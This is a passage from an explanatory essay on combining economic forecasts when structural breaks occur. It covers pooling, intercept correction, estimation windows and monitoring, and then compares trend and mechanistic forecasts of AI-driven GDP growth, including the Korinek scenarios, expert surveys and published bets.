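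A density forecast can still be useful in that situation if it gives extreme outcomes a realistic probability. Bjørnland and colleagues used monthly data from 1975 to 2025 to build a model that forecasts different parts of the distribution of oil prices separately, such as the price that oil has a 10% chance of falling below. Its forecasts of the middle of the distribution were 2–5% more accurate than those of standard models, and its forecasts of large falls were 10–25% more accurate, with the biggest gains during crises.

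Most of the improvement for large falls in oil prices came from the predictors, especially measures of uncertainty and financial stress, not from pooling. For large rises, the new model usually did worse than existing models in which volatility changes over time, but combinations that included the new model recovered the lost accuracy. This is evidence about how to describe the risk of a price spike, but it doesn't show that a pool would have predicted the 2022 spike. Oil prices are also far more volatile than output or consumer prices.

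The pandemic was a clear case of a break that came after forecasts were made. No ordinary economic variable gave any sign of it in late 2019. In Hendry and Clements's terms, averaging forecasts would have neither reduced nor worsened the first error. The evidence from oil prices can't show whether pools of growth and inflation forecasts recovered faster than single models in 2021 and 2022.

### How well the evidence supports three claims

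People who recommend combining forecasts often conflate the claims that it beats a typical model, that it beats the best model, and that it reduces the error when a break occurs.

The first claim has strong support. For a simple average, it follows partly from algebra, but the data also show how large and regular the advantage is. In Stock and Watson's study of seven countries, pooled forecasts mostly beat an autoregression for both output and inflation at all three horizons, even though the individual models mostly lost to it. The pools also beat a simple no-change forecast of inflation in most cases.

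The second claim is much weaker. People believe it partly because of the M3 competition, a large contest between forecasting methods whose organisers concluded that combination outperformed the methods it combined. Kim and colleagues describe how Koning and co-authors re-examined the results in 2005. The contest had included just one combination, of three methods, and it beat two of the three only a little more than half the time. Koning and co-authors judged the organisers' conclusion about combination unproven.

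A win rate just above half is about what one would expect from three very similar methods. Suppose three equally accurate forecasts have normally distributed errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.9. Their simple average beats any given one of them 54% of the time and has an MSFE about 7% lower. If the errors were uncorrelated, the average would win 70% of the time and cut the MSFE by two thirds. The M3 result is therefore compatible with a small real advantage, but it can't establish one, and it gives no reason to expect a large one.

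Whether a pool beats "the best model" depends partly on whether that model is chosen in advance or with hindsight. Stock and Watson occasionally found a single asset price that improved forecasts a great deal, and a forecaster with hindsight would have preferred it to a pool that gained 10%. But no asset price kept its advantage across countries and over several decades, and success before 1985 was almost no guide to success afterwards. The evidence that a pool is a good substitute for trying to pick the winner in advance is better than the evidence that it beats the winner.

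The third claim matters most for insurance and has the least support. In 2008, a pool could reduce the early errors if it already gave some weight to a model with financial frictions, which Del Negro and colleagues show forecast better under financial distress. But the Fed and the professional forecasters both missed the recession, as they had missed the inflation of the 1970s, and the oil models missed the price moves of 2020 and 2022. In those episodes, the forecasts had most of their error in common. The evidence for pooling is better for the years after a break, when only some models have adapted, and for records long enough to include several breaks of different kinds.

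All of this evidence also comes from short horizons. Stock and Watson forecast at most two years ahead, and the Fed and survey forecasts of growth and inflation are for two or three quarters ahead. Such short forecasts have two advantages over a forecast of average growth over twenty years: most of them cover periods without a break, and users see the errors soon enough to change their models or weights.

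## Other protections against breaks

Forecasters who see their errors soon after making a forecast don't have to rely on pooling. They can correct a single model for its recent errors, fit it only to recent data, or keep testing for a break and rebuild the model when they find one. These methods do better than pooling in some comparisons.

### What pooling did in the utilities example

Hendry and Clements found that pooling improved forecasts of Bates and Granger's index of British gas, electricity and water output because the straight-line and exponential trends were biased in opposite directions. The table gives the sum of squared errors over the sixteen yearly forecasts, each made after refitting the trend to the data available by then.

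| Version of the forecast | Straight line | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 263.3 | 84.4 |
| Average past error added | 211.9 | 77.0 |
| Differenced | 73.9 | 59.0 |

The best mixture of the two uncorrected forecasts had a sum of 78.8, compared with 84.4 for the exponential trend alone. On average, the straight line was 2.1 index points too low and the exponential trend 1.1 too high. Compared with the exponential trend, mixing reduced the part of the sum due to bias from about 20 to about 6, but increased the part due to errors varying around their average from about 65 to 73.

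With the average of all past errors added to each new forecast, the exponential trend did better alone than in any mixture. The straight line still did badly. Its errors were small until about 1960 and then grew quickly, so the average of all past errors lagged behind them.

Differencing worked better for both trends. The differenced straight line takes last year's output and adds the average yearly increase so far. Output in 1964 was 137, already well above the fitted line, so the ordinary straight line forecast 137 again for 1965. The differenced version forecast about 142, and actual output was 145. The differenced exponential trend scored 59.0, better even than the 60.1 from a regression with weights and a constant fitted in hindsight.

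Hendry and Clements also show that estimating weights by regression with a constant term amounts to correcting each forecast for bias and then combining the results. A fair test would compare the combined forecast with bias-corrected single forecasts. Most studies compare it with uncorrected ones, so some of the gains attributed to pooling may come from the constant.

### Adding recent errors to the next forecast

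Intercept correction adds a model's latest error to its next forecast. Suppose average growth has risen to 5%, but the forecaster from the earlier example still believes that it is 2% and that half of any departure from the average carries over to the next year.

- Growth was 5% this year and her model had forecast 3.5%, an error of +1.5.
- Her model forecasts 3.5% again for next year, and adding 1.5 gives 5%.

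If the average had never changed, her last error would have been pure noise, and the correction would add that noise to the next forecast. With a noise variance of 1, her MSFE in a stable period would double from 1 to 2.

Differencing makes the forecast depend on the latest growth rate and its latest change instead of a long-run mean.

- Growth was 5% in each of the last two years, and the long-run mean of 2% pulls the ordinary forecast down to 3.5%.
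- The differenced model starts from 5% and adds half of the latest change, which is zero, so it forecasts 5%.

Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, show that differencing a model after estimating it gives the same forecast as adding the model's last error to its original forecast. The two methods therefore lose the same amount of accuracy in a stable period.

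They also propose smoothed versions, which replace the latest values with averages over several recent periods. For this forecaster, smoothing over four years amounts to adding the average of her last four errors.

- One year after the break, only one of the four errors reflects it, so the correction removes a quarter of the bias.
- Four years after the break, all four do, and the correction removes the whole bias.

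The next table gives her MSFE under each rule. It includes a rule that adds only half of the last error.

| Amount added to the forecast | Stable period | Year of the break | One year later | Four years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Last error | 2.00 | 4.25 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Half of last error | 1.25 | 3.50 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Average of last four errors | 1.25 | 3.50 | 2.52 | 1.25 |

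Leaving aside the year of the break, adding the whole last error to the next forecast is worthwhile only if the years after a break make up more than about 44% of the total, while adding half of it is worthwhile only above about 15%. Every correction worsens the forecast for the year of the break, because the earlier errors contain noise but no sign of the shift.

Castle and her co-authors call these methods a form of insurance, as Hendry and Clements call pooling, but warn that correction can make forecasts worse if the economy soon returns to its old regime or if the data are faulty. If a statistical agency first reports growth of 5% and later revises it to 3%, a forecaster who corrected for the first figure has carried the agency's error into her forecast. She can't tell a measurement error from a break with only one observation, and the two require opposite adjustments.

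Castle and colleagues tested the methods on British data from the years after the financial crisis. One of their models was a vector autoregression, which forecasts several variables from their own and each other's past values. The table gives typical errors (the square root of the MSFE), in percentage points, for forecasts of annual output growth one quarter ahead and of the unemployment rate one year ahead.

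| Forecast | Output growth, 2008–11 | Unemployment, 2009–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Vector autoregression | 2.04 | 0.90 |
| The same model, differenced | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| Equal-weight pool of all methods | 1.16 | 1.00 |

For output growth, a simple autoregression with its last error added to the forecast was the most accurate of the thirteen methods. Its typical error was 0.98, compared with 1.65 without the correction. The pool came fifth, ahead of every standard model that lacked a correction. Its forecasts were still 0.4 points too high on average, because it included models that kept forecasting a return to the old growth rate. The corrected autoregression's forecasts were only 0.1 points too high. In forecasts of quarterly growth instead, the pool came ninth.

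Unemployment had no location shift in 2009–14, and the corrections raised the typical errors of four models by 22% to 43%. This result comes from only six yearly forecasts, but it agrees with the algebra. In 1944–49 and 1975–80, when unemployment did shift, robust devices beat the standard models. Castle and colleagues do not explain how a forecaster could know in advance whether a period will contain a shift. They also used a single set of output figures published in 2011, so their corrections relied on cleaner data than forecasters had at the time.

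### Choosing which data to use

A forecaster can also keep her model and change the data she fits it to. Suppose growth varies independently from year to year with a variance of 4, and she forecasts it with its average over a window of past years. The true average rises from 2% to 5%, and she makes her next forecast after five years at the new level.

| Estimation window | Average forecast after the shift | MSFE after the shift | MSFE without a shift |
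|---|---|---|---|
| Last 40 years | 2.4% | 11.0 | 4.10 |
| Last 10 years | 3.5% | 6.7 | 4.40 |
| Average over all windows of 1 to 40 years | 3.1% | 7.7 | 4.19 |

After a break, data from the old average drop out of a short estimation window sooner, but a short window estimates a stable average less precisely. A forecaster can avoid choosing a window by averaging the forecasts from every possible one. This is a kind of forecast combination in which the forecasts come from one model fitted to different samples.

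Monitoring means testing for a break each time a new figure arrives. The forecaster adds up her model's errors and raises an alarm when the total drifts too far from zero. If her forecasts are 1.5 points too low every year, the errors add up to about 6 points over four years. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 point a year would, on its own, give a four-year total with a standard deviation of 2 points. She needs stricter thresholds than for a single test, because a test repeated often enough will eventually give a false alarm.

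*Robust Forecast Methods and Monitoring during Structural Change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2013) compares these methods. Its monitoring forecaster waits five periods after an alarm, fits a second model to the data since the alarm, and gradually moves all the weight to it. The table shows results from simulations in which the intercept of a series shifts once, ten periods after forecasting begins, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Each figure is the typical error divided by that of a model fitted to the whole sample, so figures below 1 are improvements.

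| Method | No shift | Shift of 0.4 | Shift of 0.8 | Shift of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, with a 20-period changeover | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Last 20 periods only | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Last 60 periods only | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Average over all windows | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Old data discounted by 5% a period | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Old data discounted by 10–30% a period | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

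Monitoring adds almost no error in a stable period, but it also helps little after a shift, because a small shift takes a long time to detect and a new model needs data. The 20-period window helps most after a large shift but raises the typical error by 9% when there is no shift. Averaging over windows helps somewhat less after a large shift, but in a stable period it raises the error by only 1%.

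Eklund and colleagues found a similar pattern in 94 British and 97 American quarterly series, which they forecast one quarter ahead. Tests on the full record detected breaks in 33 of the British series but only 6 of the American ones. In Britain, averaging over windows did best, with a typical error 8% lower than the full-sample model's in 1992–99 and 10% lower in 2000–08. In the United States, its error was 3% higher than the full-sample model's in 1975–86, 1% lower in 1986–97 and 5% lower in 1998–2008. Monitoring reduced the error by 2–3% in Britain and made hardly any difference in the United States. The advantage of using recent data thus seems to depend on how often breaks occur, which a forecaster knows only roughly. The series end in 2008, so these results include little of the financial crisis.

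### Correcting the pool's own errors

Forecasters can use pooling and correction together. Liu and Vasnev noticed that the errors of Bates and Granger's combined airline forecast tend to persist, with a correlation of about 0.54 between one month's error and the next. They added half of each month's error to the next month's combined forecast. In March the combination was too low by 21, so they raised the April forecast by 10.5, which cut April's error from 20 to 9.5. In May the correction made the forecast worse, turning an error of −3 into −13. Over the year, the correction cut the MSFE from 150 to 103, a larger gain than pooling, which had cut it from the better method's 188 to 150.

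The arithmetic resembles that of an intercept correction, but the reasoning differs. Forecasters who use an intercept correction take the last error as evidence that the mean has shifted. Liu and Vasnev treat it as one of a run of related errors, and forecasters can estimate from past data how much of it to carry forward. If errors average zero and successive errors have a correlation of r, adding half of the last error to the next forecast multiplies the MSFE by 1.25 − r, so it helps only if r is above 0.25.

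A break can push the correlation below that point. Liu and Vasnev simulated two forecasts whose error persistence changed halfway through 120 periods. The table gives the corrected pool's MSFE after the break, relative to the uncorrected pool's.

| Change in the two forecasts' error persistence | Adding half of the last error | Adding a share estimated from all past errors |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.2 and 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
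| Rises from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Falls from 0.6 to 0.1 in one forecast only | 0.67 | 0.68 |

When persistence falls in both forecasts, correcting makes the pool worse at first, and estimating the share does more harm than fixing it at one half. The estimated share still reflects the persistence of the old regime, so it raises the MSFE by 35% in the first twelve periods after the break. Over the full 120 periods, both corrections lower the MSFE by about a quarter, so a forecaster who checked only the long-run record would miss the early increase.

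Liu and Vasnev also corrected the average one-quarter-ahead forecast in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Outside 2020–22, adding half of the last error to the forecast cut the typical error by 14% for unemployment and by 15% for both output and industrial production. When the pandemic years were included, the correction raised the typical error for unemployment by 16%, because it carried huge one-off errors into the next quarter's forecast.

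For consumer price inflation, the correction did not improve forecasts in 1981–99 and made them 6% worse in 2000–19, but it cut the typical error by 30% in 2022–25. One would expect errors to persist like this after a location shift that forecasters were slow to absorb, but fourteen quarters are too few to establish that one occurred.

Much of this improvement wasn't available in practice. A forecaster answering the survey in the second quarter doesn't yet know second-quarter output, so she can't know her latest error. When Liu and Vasnev used only published figures, the best correction gained 1% for unemployment outside the pandemic and almost nothing for the other three variables, though it still gained 12% for inflation in 2022–25. The benefit also shrinks at longer horizons. Four quarters ahead, even the best fixed correction reduced typical errors by only 1–3% outside the pandemic.

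### Adapting to a break and anticipating one

All these methods need data from after the break, so they shorten the time a forecaster keeps making the same mistake but can't help with a forecast she has already issued. Hendry and Mizon (2001) point out in *Forecasting in the Presence of Structural Breaks and Policy Regime Shifts* that no method protects against an unanticipated break that comes after the forecast. But they add that a model containing the right causal link can estimate the effect of a change known in advance.

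Hendry and Mizon describe a finance minister who receives the best available statistical forecast and announces a major policy change in response. If the forecast assumes that next year's growth will equal this year's, the announcement doesn't change it. Suppose the forecast is 2%, and an economic model with a poor recent record estimates that the new policy will add 1 point. They suggest adding the estimated effect to the statistical forecast, which gives 3%. If nothing else changes, this reduces the error as long as the policy's true effect is more than half a point. The economic model's poor record doesn't make it useless for this purpose, because it may have failed for reasons unrelated to the policy.

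A pool can include such a model before the break. Suppose the forecaster who assumes average growth of 2% pools her forecast equally with that of a rival who assumes 5% and the same carry-over. Their pool has an MSFE of 1.56 both in a stable period and in the year the average rises to 5%. Intercept correction would have given her 4.25 in the year of the break. If the rival gets a weight of only 10%, the pool's MSFE is 1.02 in the stable period and 2.82 in the year of the break. A few years after the break, adding the average of the last four errors brings her own model's MSFE down to 1.25. There is therefore more reason to pool if the first years after a break matter, but a forecaster who can revise every year may do better by correcting.

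But the rival's model must already exist and be roughly right. Castle and colleagues list the requirements for forecasting a break. The break must be predictable, and relevant information must exist and reach the forecaster in time. Her model must already use that information, she needs a way to select that model, and the forecast must be accurate enough to be useful. Pooling relaxes only the need to select the right model in advance.

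## What trend and mechanistic models say about AI-driven growth

A pool of growth forecasts can allow for an AI-driven acceleration only if someone has modelled one. Many economists have, and their results differ widely. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who thinks AI might add about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth over the next few years. He also cites Epoch AI, a think tank that studies AI trends, which has suggested that growth could exceed 20% a year under certain conditions. Extrapolations of past growth also vary, depending on how much of the past a forecaster uses.

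### Two trends in the same history

The usual trend forecast extends the record of the richest economies. Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that US output per head has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, with the Great Depression the only real departure from that trend. Growth in England and Western Europe has been less steady. Forecasts of total output are similar, with a typical baseline from government agencies and private forecasters of 2.0% a year for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey.

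In December 2026 Wall Street's forecasts were close to this trend too. The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026) reports that large banks expected the US economy to grow by 1.9–2.5% in 2027, after about 2.6% in 2026. The banks also consider current spending, taxes and interest rates, so their forecasts aren't pure extrapolations. In those forecasts, AI affects growth mainly through investment and stock-market wealth. David Mericle of Goldman Sachs doesn't expect AI to displace workers faster until at least 2028.

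Extending the 2% trend line assumes that average growth stays constant, but average growth can also fall. US productivity growth slowed sharply in the early 1970s, so forecasts that extended the post-war trend would have been too high.

A much longer record gives a very different forecast. Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a power-law curve to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. On this curve, growth keeps speeding up and output approaches infinity by 2047. Infinite output is impossible, but a forecaster who extends the curve predicts a huge acceleration without modeling AI.

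On a simple power law, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before output becomes infinite:

growth rate = c / (2047 − year)

In the data Davidson cites, world growth first exceeded 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Setting c at 2 matches the first two dates but gives 1.4% for 1905, which is too low, and 9.5% for 2026, far above Fortune's (2026) global growth figure of 3.5%. Roodman's own fit is more careful, but this rough calculation shows how far growth has fallen behind the long-run curve.

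Davidson's explanation is that for most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback loop ended around 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children as incomes rose. It might restart if AI systems could do the research that a larger population would have done. Based on the historical data alone, Davidson would put some weight on both trends, with more on the 2% line for the near future and more on the long-run curve for the distant future.

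### Automating production and automating research

Trammell and Korinek's review of the research on AI and growth describes two ways AI could raise growth. One is by automating production. Normally, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains. If capital earns 40% of income, the standard formula implies that doubling the machines raises output by only about a third. But if machines could do everything workers do, doubling the machines would double output, and the extra output could pay for still more machines.

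The other channel is the automation of research. AI that helps discover better technology, including better AI, could speed up growth further. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate from past data implying that research effort must rise by about 2.9% for every 1% rise in the stock of ideas to keep ideas growing at a steady rate. The growth of ideas would therefore speed up if a 1% improvement in technology allowed AI to add more than 2.9% to research effort. If AI added less, a one-off boost to research would gradually fade.

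Bottlenecks restrain both channels. A builder who gets architectural drawings for free still has to pour concrete, and a laboratory with brilliant AI researchers still has to wait for its experiments. Korinek and colleagues allow for this by assuming that a cheap task can't easily take the place of an expensive one. Suppose AI took over tasks that account for a share s of all spending and did them at no cost. Under their assumption, and before any extra investment, productivity would be multiplied by

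1 / (1 − s)²

If s is 4%, productivity rises by 8.5%. If s is 30%, productivity roughly doubles. That would be extraordinary, but it is still a finite gain, even with free labour on nearly a third of the economy's tasks.

Economists disagree about how tight these bottlenecks are. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) summarises an essay in which Charles Jones accepts that AI will keep improving very quickly but expects only a modest effect on growth for a decade or two. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered nine objections to a tenfold acceleration in growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none of them decisively ruled it out. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, simulations with the GATE model produced growth above 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated, which surprised the researchers who ran them.

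### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues offer the most detailed recent mechanistic model. They start with an economy that would grow by 2% a year without AI, and divide its workers into cognitive workers, such as managers and office staff, and everyone else. In their model, AI affects only cognitive work. They then choose how much of that work AI can do, how widely people use it, and how much it saves.

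| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work on those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in the cost of work done with AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP in 2030, relative to no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
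| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Most of the difference between scenarios comes from multiplication. In the substantial scenario AI affects 30% of tasks and does 40% of the work on them, so it performs 12% of the economy's work. The paper measures cost savings in logarithms, and a 36% fall in cost counts as 0.45. Labour earns 60% of income. The gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, is therefore roughly

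0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2%

GDP rises by more than this, mainly because automated work needs machines and the economy invests in them. The capital stock ends up nearly 14% larger than it would have been without AI. Compared with the modest scenario, the extreme one has 2.5 times the share of tasks, 3 times the share of use and about 2.7 times the saving, which together make the productivity gain about twenty times as large.

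The results also depend on how easily the economy can add capital. In the extreme scenario, the GDP gain falls to 21% if capital is scarce and rises to 43% if investors will supply any amount of it at the same return.

The authors attach no probabilities to these scenarios. Averaging the three growth rates gives 7.7%, but this assumes the scenarios are equally likely, which nothing in the paper supports.

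The publisher also has an interest in the subject. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI models and may benefit if people expect AI to have large effects. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) identifies Korinek and his co-author Peter McCrory as Anthropic economists, and some inputs come from data on how people use Anthropic's model, Claude. But the authors publish their equations, include a modest scenario close to Acemoglu's estimate, and say that the views are their own. One of them, Charles Jones, expects only modest effects on growth for a decade or two.

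### Why 15% growth might not last

In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4% in one year because AI is taking over work very quickly. This is not a forecast that growth will stay at that rate. The paper's adoption curves imply that AI's share of all work rises from about 17% to 30% during 2029. If the same curves continued after 2030, where the paper stops, the share would rise by only about 5 percentage points in 2032, because AI would be running out of cognitive work to take over.

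*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of effect to the light bulb. Productivity grew faster while people were adopting electric light, then went back to growing at its old rate from a higher level. They contrast the light bulb with technologies whose effects on growth last longer, and regard AI's effect on innovation as a crucial open question.

This matters for the ministry, which wants a forecast of average growth over twenty years. If AI makes GDP 32% larger by 2030 and growth then drops straight back to 2%, growth would average about 3.4% over the twenty years. That is well above the trend forecast but far below 8%. By the end of the period, the trend model would again forecast annual growth correctly.

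Automated research could keep growth high for longer, but it adds little in this model. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues call their innovation effects a likely lower bound because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says that AI systems that improve themselves would probably drive the extreme scenario. But any such self-improvement enters the model through assumed productivity gains, so the model can't show whether it will happen.

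### One formula, a tenfold difference

Mechanistic forecasters can disagree even when they use the same equation. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 estimates of the ten-year gain in total factor productivity (TFP), one by Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Each estimate is the product of four numbers.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
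|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value of exposed work | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

Acemoglu's inputs each differ from Aghion and Bunel's by no more than a factor of three. If Acemoglu used only their share of exposed tasks, his ten-year gain would rise from 0.66% to about 2%. Also using their share of profitable tasks would raise it to 4.3%, and adding their cost saving would raise it to 6.4%.

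The equation therefore does little to narrow the range of forecasts. The result depends mostly on judgements about what AI can do and how soon firms will find it worth using, and both are changing quickly.

### What people expect when asked

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and GDP growth of 2.5% a year, only about half a point above the official baselines. The experts forecast much larger economic effects if AI progress were "rapid", with systems surpassing people at many cognitive and physical tasks.

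The five medians are all 2.5%, so averaging them gives the same forecast and offers no insurance. Even the median forecast from people inside AI companies doesn't differ.

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI itself, including how soon it will match professionals at various tasks, how widely people will use it and how much time it will save. They ran the answers through their model. The median result was growth of 5.3% a year in 2030, and the middle half of the results were between 3% and 10%.

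The two surveys had different samples and questions, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that people's views about AI may not match their views about growth. Someone can expect AI to do most professional tasks by 2030 and still forecast 2.5% growth, perhaps because they doubt the economy will change so fast or haven't worked out what their views on AI imply. Survey forecasts may therefore be closer to the trend view than respondents' beliefs about AI would suggest.

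Some people in the AI industry predict much faster growth. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI could push growth to something like 10–15% a year. The essay that OODA Loop summarises concludes that double-digit growth in advanced economies is extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years.

According to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), three people staked $60,000 in August 2026 that US GDP per head will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't. At those stakes, betting on fast growth pays on average only if its probability is above 20%. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario would meet the bet's condition. The stakes don't measure either side's exact beliefs, and five people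 aren't a representative sample.

### Choosing two methods doesn't guarantee two different errors

It is tempting to think of trend forecasts as slow and mechanistic forecasts as fast. The published forecasts don't fit that description.

| | Little or no acceleration | Large acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Trend view | The 2% line since 1870 | Roodman's power law |
| Mechanistic view | Acemoglu; the modest scenario | GATE; the extreme scenario |

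Suppose the ministry pools the 2% line with Acemoglu's model. The methods differ, but both forecasts are close to 2%. If growth rises to 5%, both forecasts and their average will be about 3 points too low. If the ministry instead pools Roodman's curve with the extreme scenario and AI disappoints, both forecasts will be far too high.

Combining the 2% line with Roodman's curve may offer more protection than either of these pools, even though both are trend forecasts. They are so far apart that moderate growth would fall between them, and their errors would partly offset. Whether errors offset depends on the forecasts' numbers and assumptions, not on whether a forecaster fitted a curve or wrote down a production function.

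Mechanistic models can also predict a slowdown. In the models that Davidson considers most plausible for recent history, growth continues only if the number of researchers keeps rising, because ideas get harder to find. As population growth slows, these models forecast slower growth in income per head. Combining such a model with the 2% line adds a lower forecast to the pool and gives no extra protection against an acceleration.

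### Errors that both views could share

The two views also share assumptions. Korinek and colleagues add AI's effects to a path of 2% growth, which they base partly on past productivity growth, so their model includes a trend forecast. If slower growth in research reduced that underlying rate to 1% and AI added 0.4 percentage points, the economy would grow by 1.4%. The trend forecast of 2% and the modest scenario's 2.4% would then both be too high.

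An investment bust could have the same effect. Bank of America's economists warn that a collapse in AI spending would probably hit share prices, consumption and jobs, and raise the risk of recession. A long-run trend includes past recessions only on average, and Korinek and colleagues leave out business cycles, financial disruption and catastrophic risks.

Both could also be too low. The three scenarios exclude rapid advances in robotics, which might automate the physical work that limits growth in the model. Combined with faster automated research, such advances could push growth above the trend and perhaps above the extreme scenario.

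Mechanistic models also depend on the past, though less obviously. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey objects to a growth model fitted to more than 40 years of data, because AI may change the parameters it treats as constant. Korinek and colleagues likewise use historical estimates of how easily one task can replace another and how fast ideas get harder to find. If AI changes those relationships, their model will face a structural break just as a trend model would.

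The pool of forecasters is also smaller than it looks from the number of papers. Korinek worked on the Anthropic scenarios, the review with Trammell and a 2023 forecast that Cunningham (2025) lists as 2.8 percentage points of extra growth a year. Jones helped develop the theory of research that several of these models use. Forecasters who share co-authors and equations will probably make some of the same mistakes.

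Trend and mechanistic forecasts rely on the same GDP statistics. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that these can overstate AI's immediate contribution, because they count huge spending on data centres, and understate its wider benefits for productivity. One reason for the understatement is that firms often record the cost of training a model as a current expense rather than an investment. If official figures miss part of what AI adds, both kinds of forecast could look accurate while understating true growth, and averaging them wouldn't reveal the problem.

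### Do the latest figures show a break?

US productivity has grown faster in recent years, but not by enough to establish a location shift. The latest Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, published on 5 November 2026, show that output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). It has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019.

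A difference of 0.7 points would matter a great deal if it lasted, but it could easily be chance. If annual productivity growth varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between a seven-year average and a twelve-year average has a standard error of about 0.7 points, as large as the observed change. The figures are also uncertain. The same release revised second-quarter growth up by 0.7 points, from 1.4% to 2.1%.

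The timing isn't clear evidence of an AI effect either. The current business cycle began about three years before ChatGPT came out, and it includes the pandemic. According to Fortune, Bank of America estimated in May 2026 that AI's visible effect on the economy was just 0.1%, although the bank expects a much larger boom eventually. Growth of about 2.6% in 2026 is above the 2% trend, but part of it comes from building data centres, which raises output even if nobody becomes more productive by using them.

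Labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. This is weak evidence for any particular model. Automation would lower the share, but it was falling long before generative AI, and in the modest scenario AI lowers it by only 0.6 percentage points by 2030.

In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares official US budget forecasts, included a productivity gain from AI in its baseline for the first time, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. CSIS warns that government revenue could fall short if the gain doesn't arrive. The baseline is also no longer a pure trend forecast, so its errors may now be more like those of the mechanistic models.

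The absence of a clear break so far is weak evidence against a later acceleration. Korinek and colleagues start all three scenarios from the same data for mid-2026, when they estimate that AI does only about 1.4% of the economy's work. The scenarios hardly differ until after 2027, so GDP data up to late 2026 are compatible with growth of either 2.4% or 15.4% in 2030. Earlier evidence may come from the model's inputs, such as how many tasks AI can do, how often workers use it and how much time it saves, because economists can measure these before they have much effect on GDP.

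## Whether the insurance argument covers a break caused by AI

Output figures up to late 2026 are compatible with both slow and very fast growth in 2030, so the ministry has to weight the trend view and the mechanistic view before the data can help much. Hendry and Clements's work suggests an argument for averaging them. It has four premises:

1. The two views are wrong in different ways.
2. Their errors therefore partly offset each other.
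3. The ministry makes many forecasts, so each view has its bad periods and the average never does as badly.
4. Nobody knows in advance which view will fail.

Whether the first premise holds depends on which forecasts are in the pool, since some mechanistic models predict almost the same growth as the 2% trend. It probably holds for a pool of one forecast near 2% and one near 15%. The other three premises are harder to defend when the break is a single, unprecedented change in how the economy works.

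### Forecasters who already mix the two views

Some people who forecast AI's effects already give weight to both kinds of evidence, but for reasons other than insurance. Davidson shifts weight from the 2% trend to the long-run curve at longer horizons because the trend has better data and the curve covers a longer period. He also argues that growth has sped up a great deal over history and nobody fully understands why, so 120 years of steady growth aren't enough to rule out another acceleration.

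In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecasting group AI Futures Project builds a mechanistic model of AI progress but also gives weight to a simple extrapolation of AI companies' revenue. If revenue of about $20 billion kept growing 4.1-fold a year, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group admits there is "something silly" about this extrapolation, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

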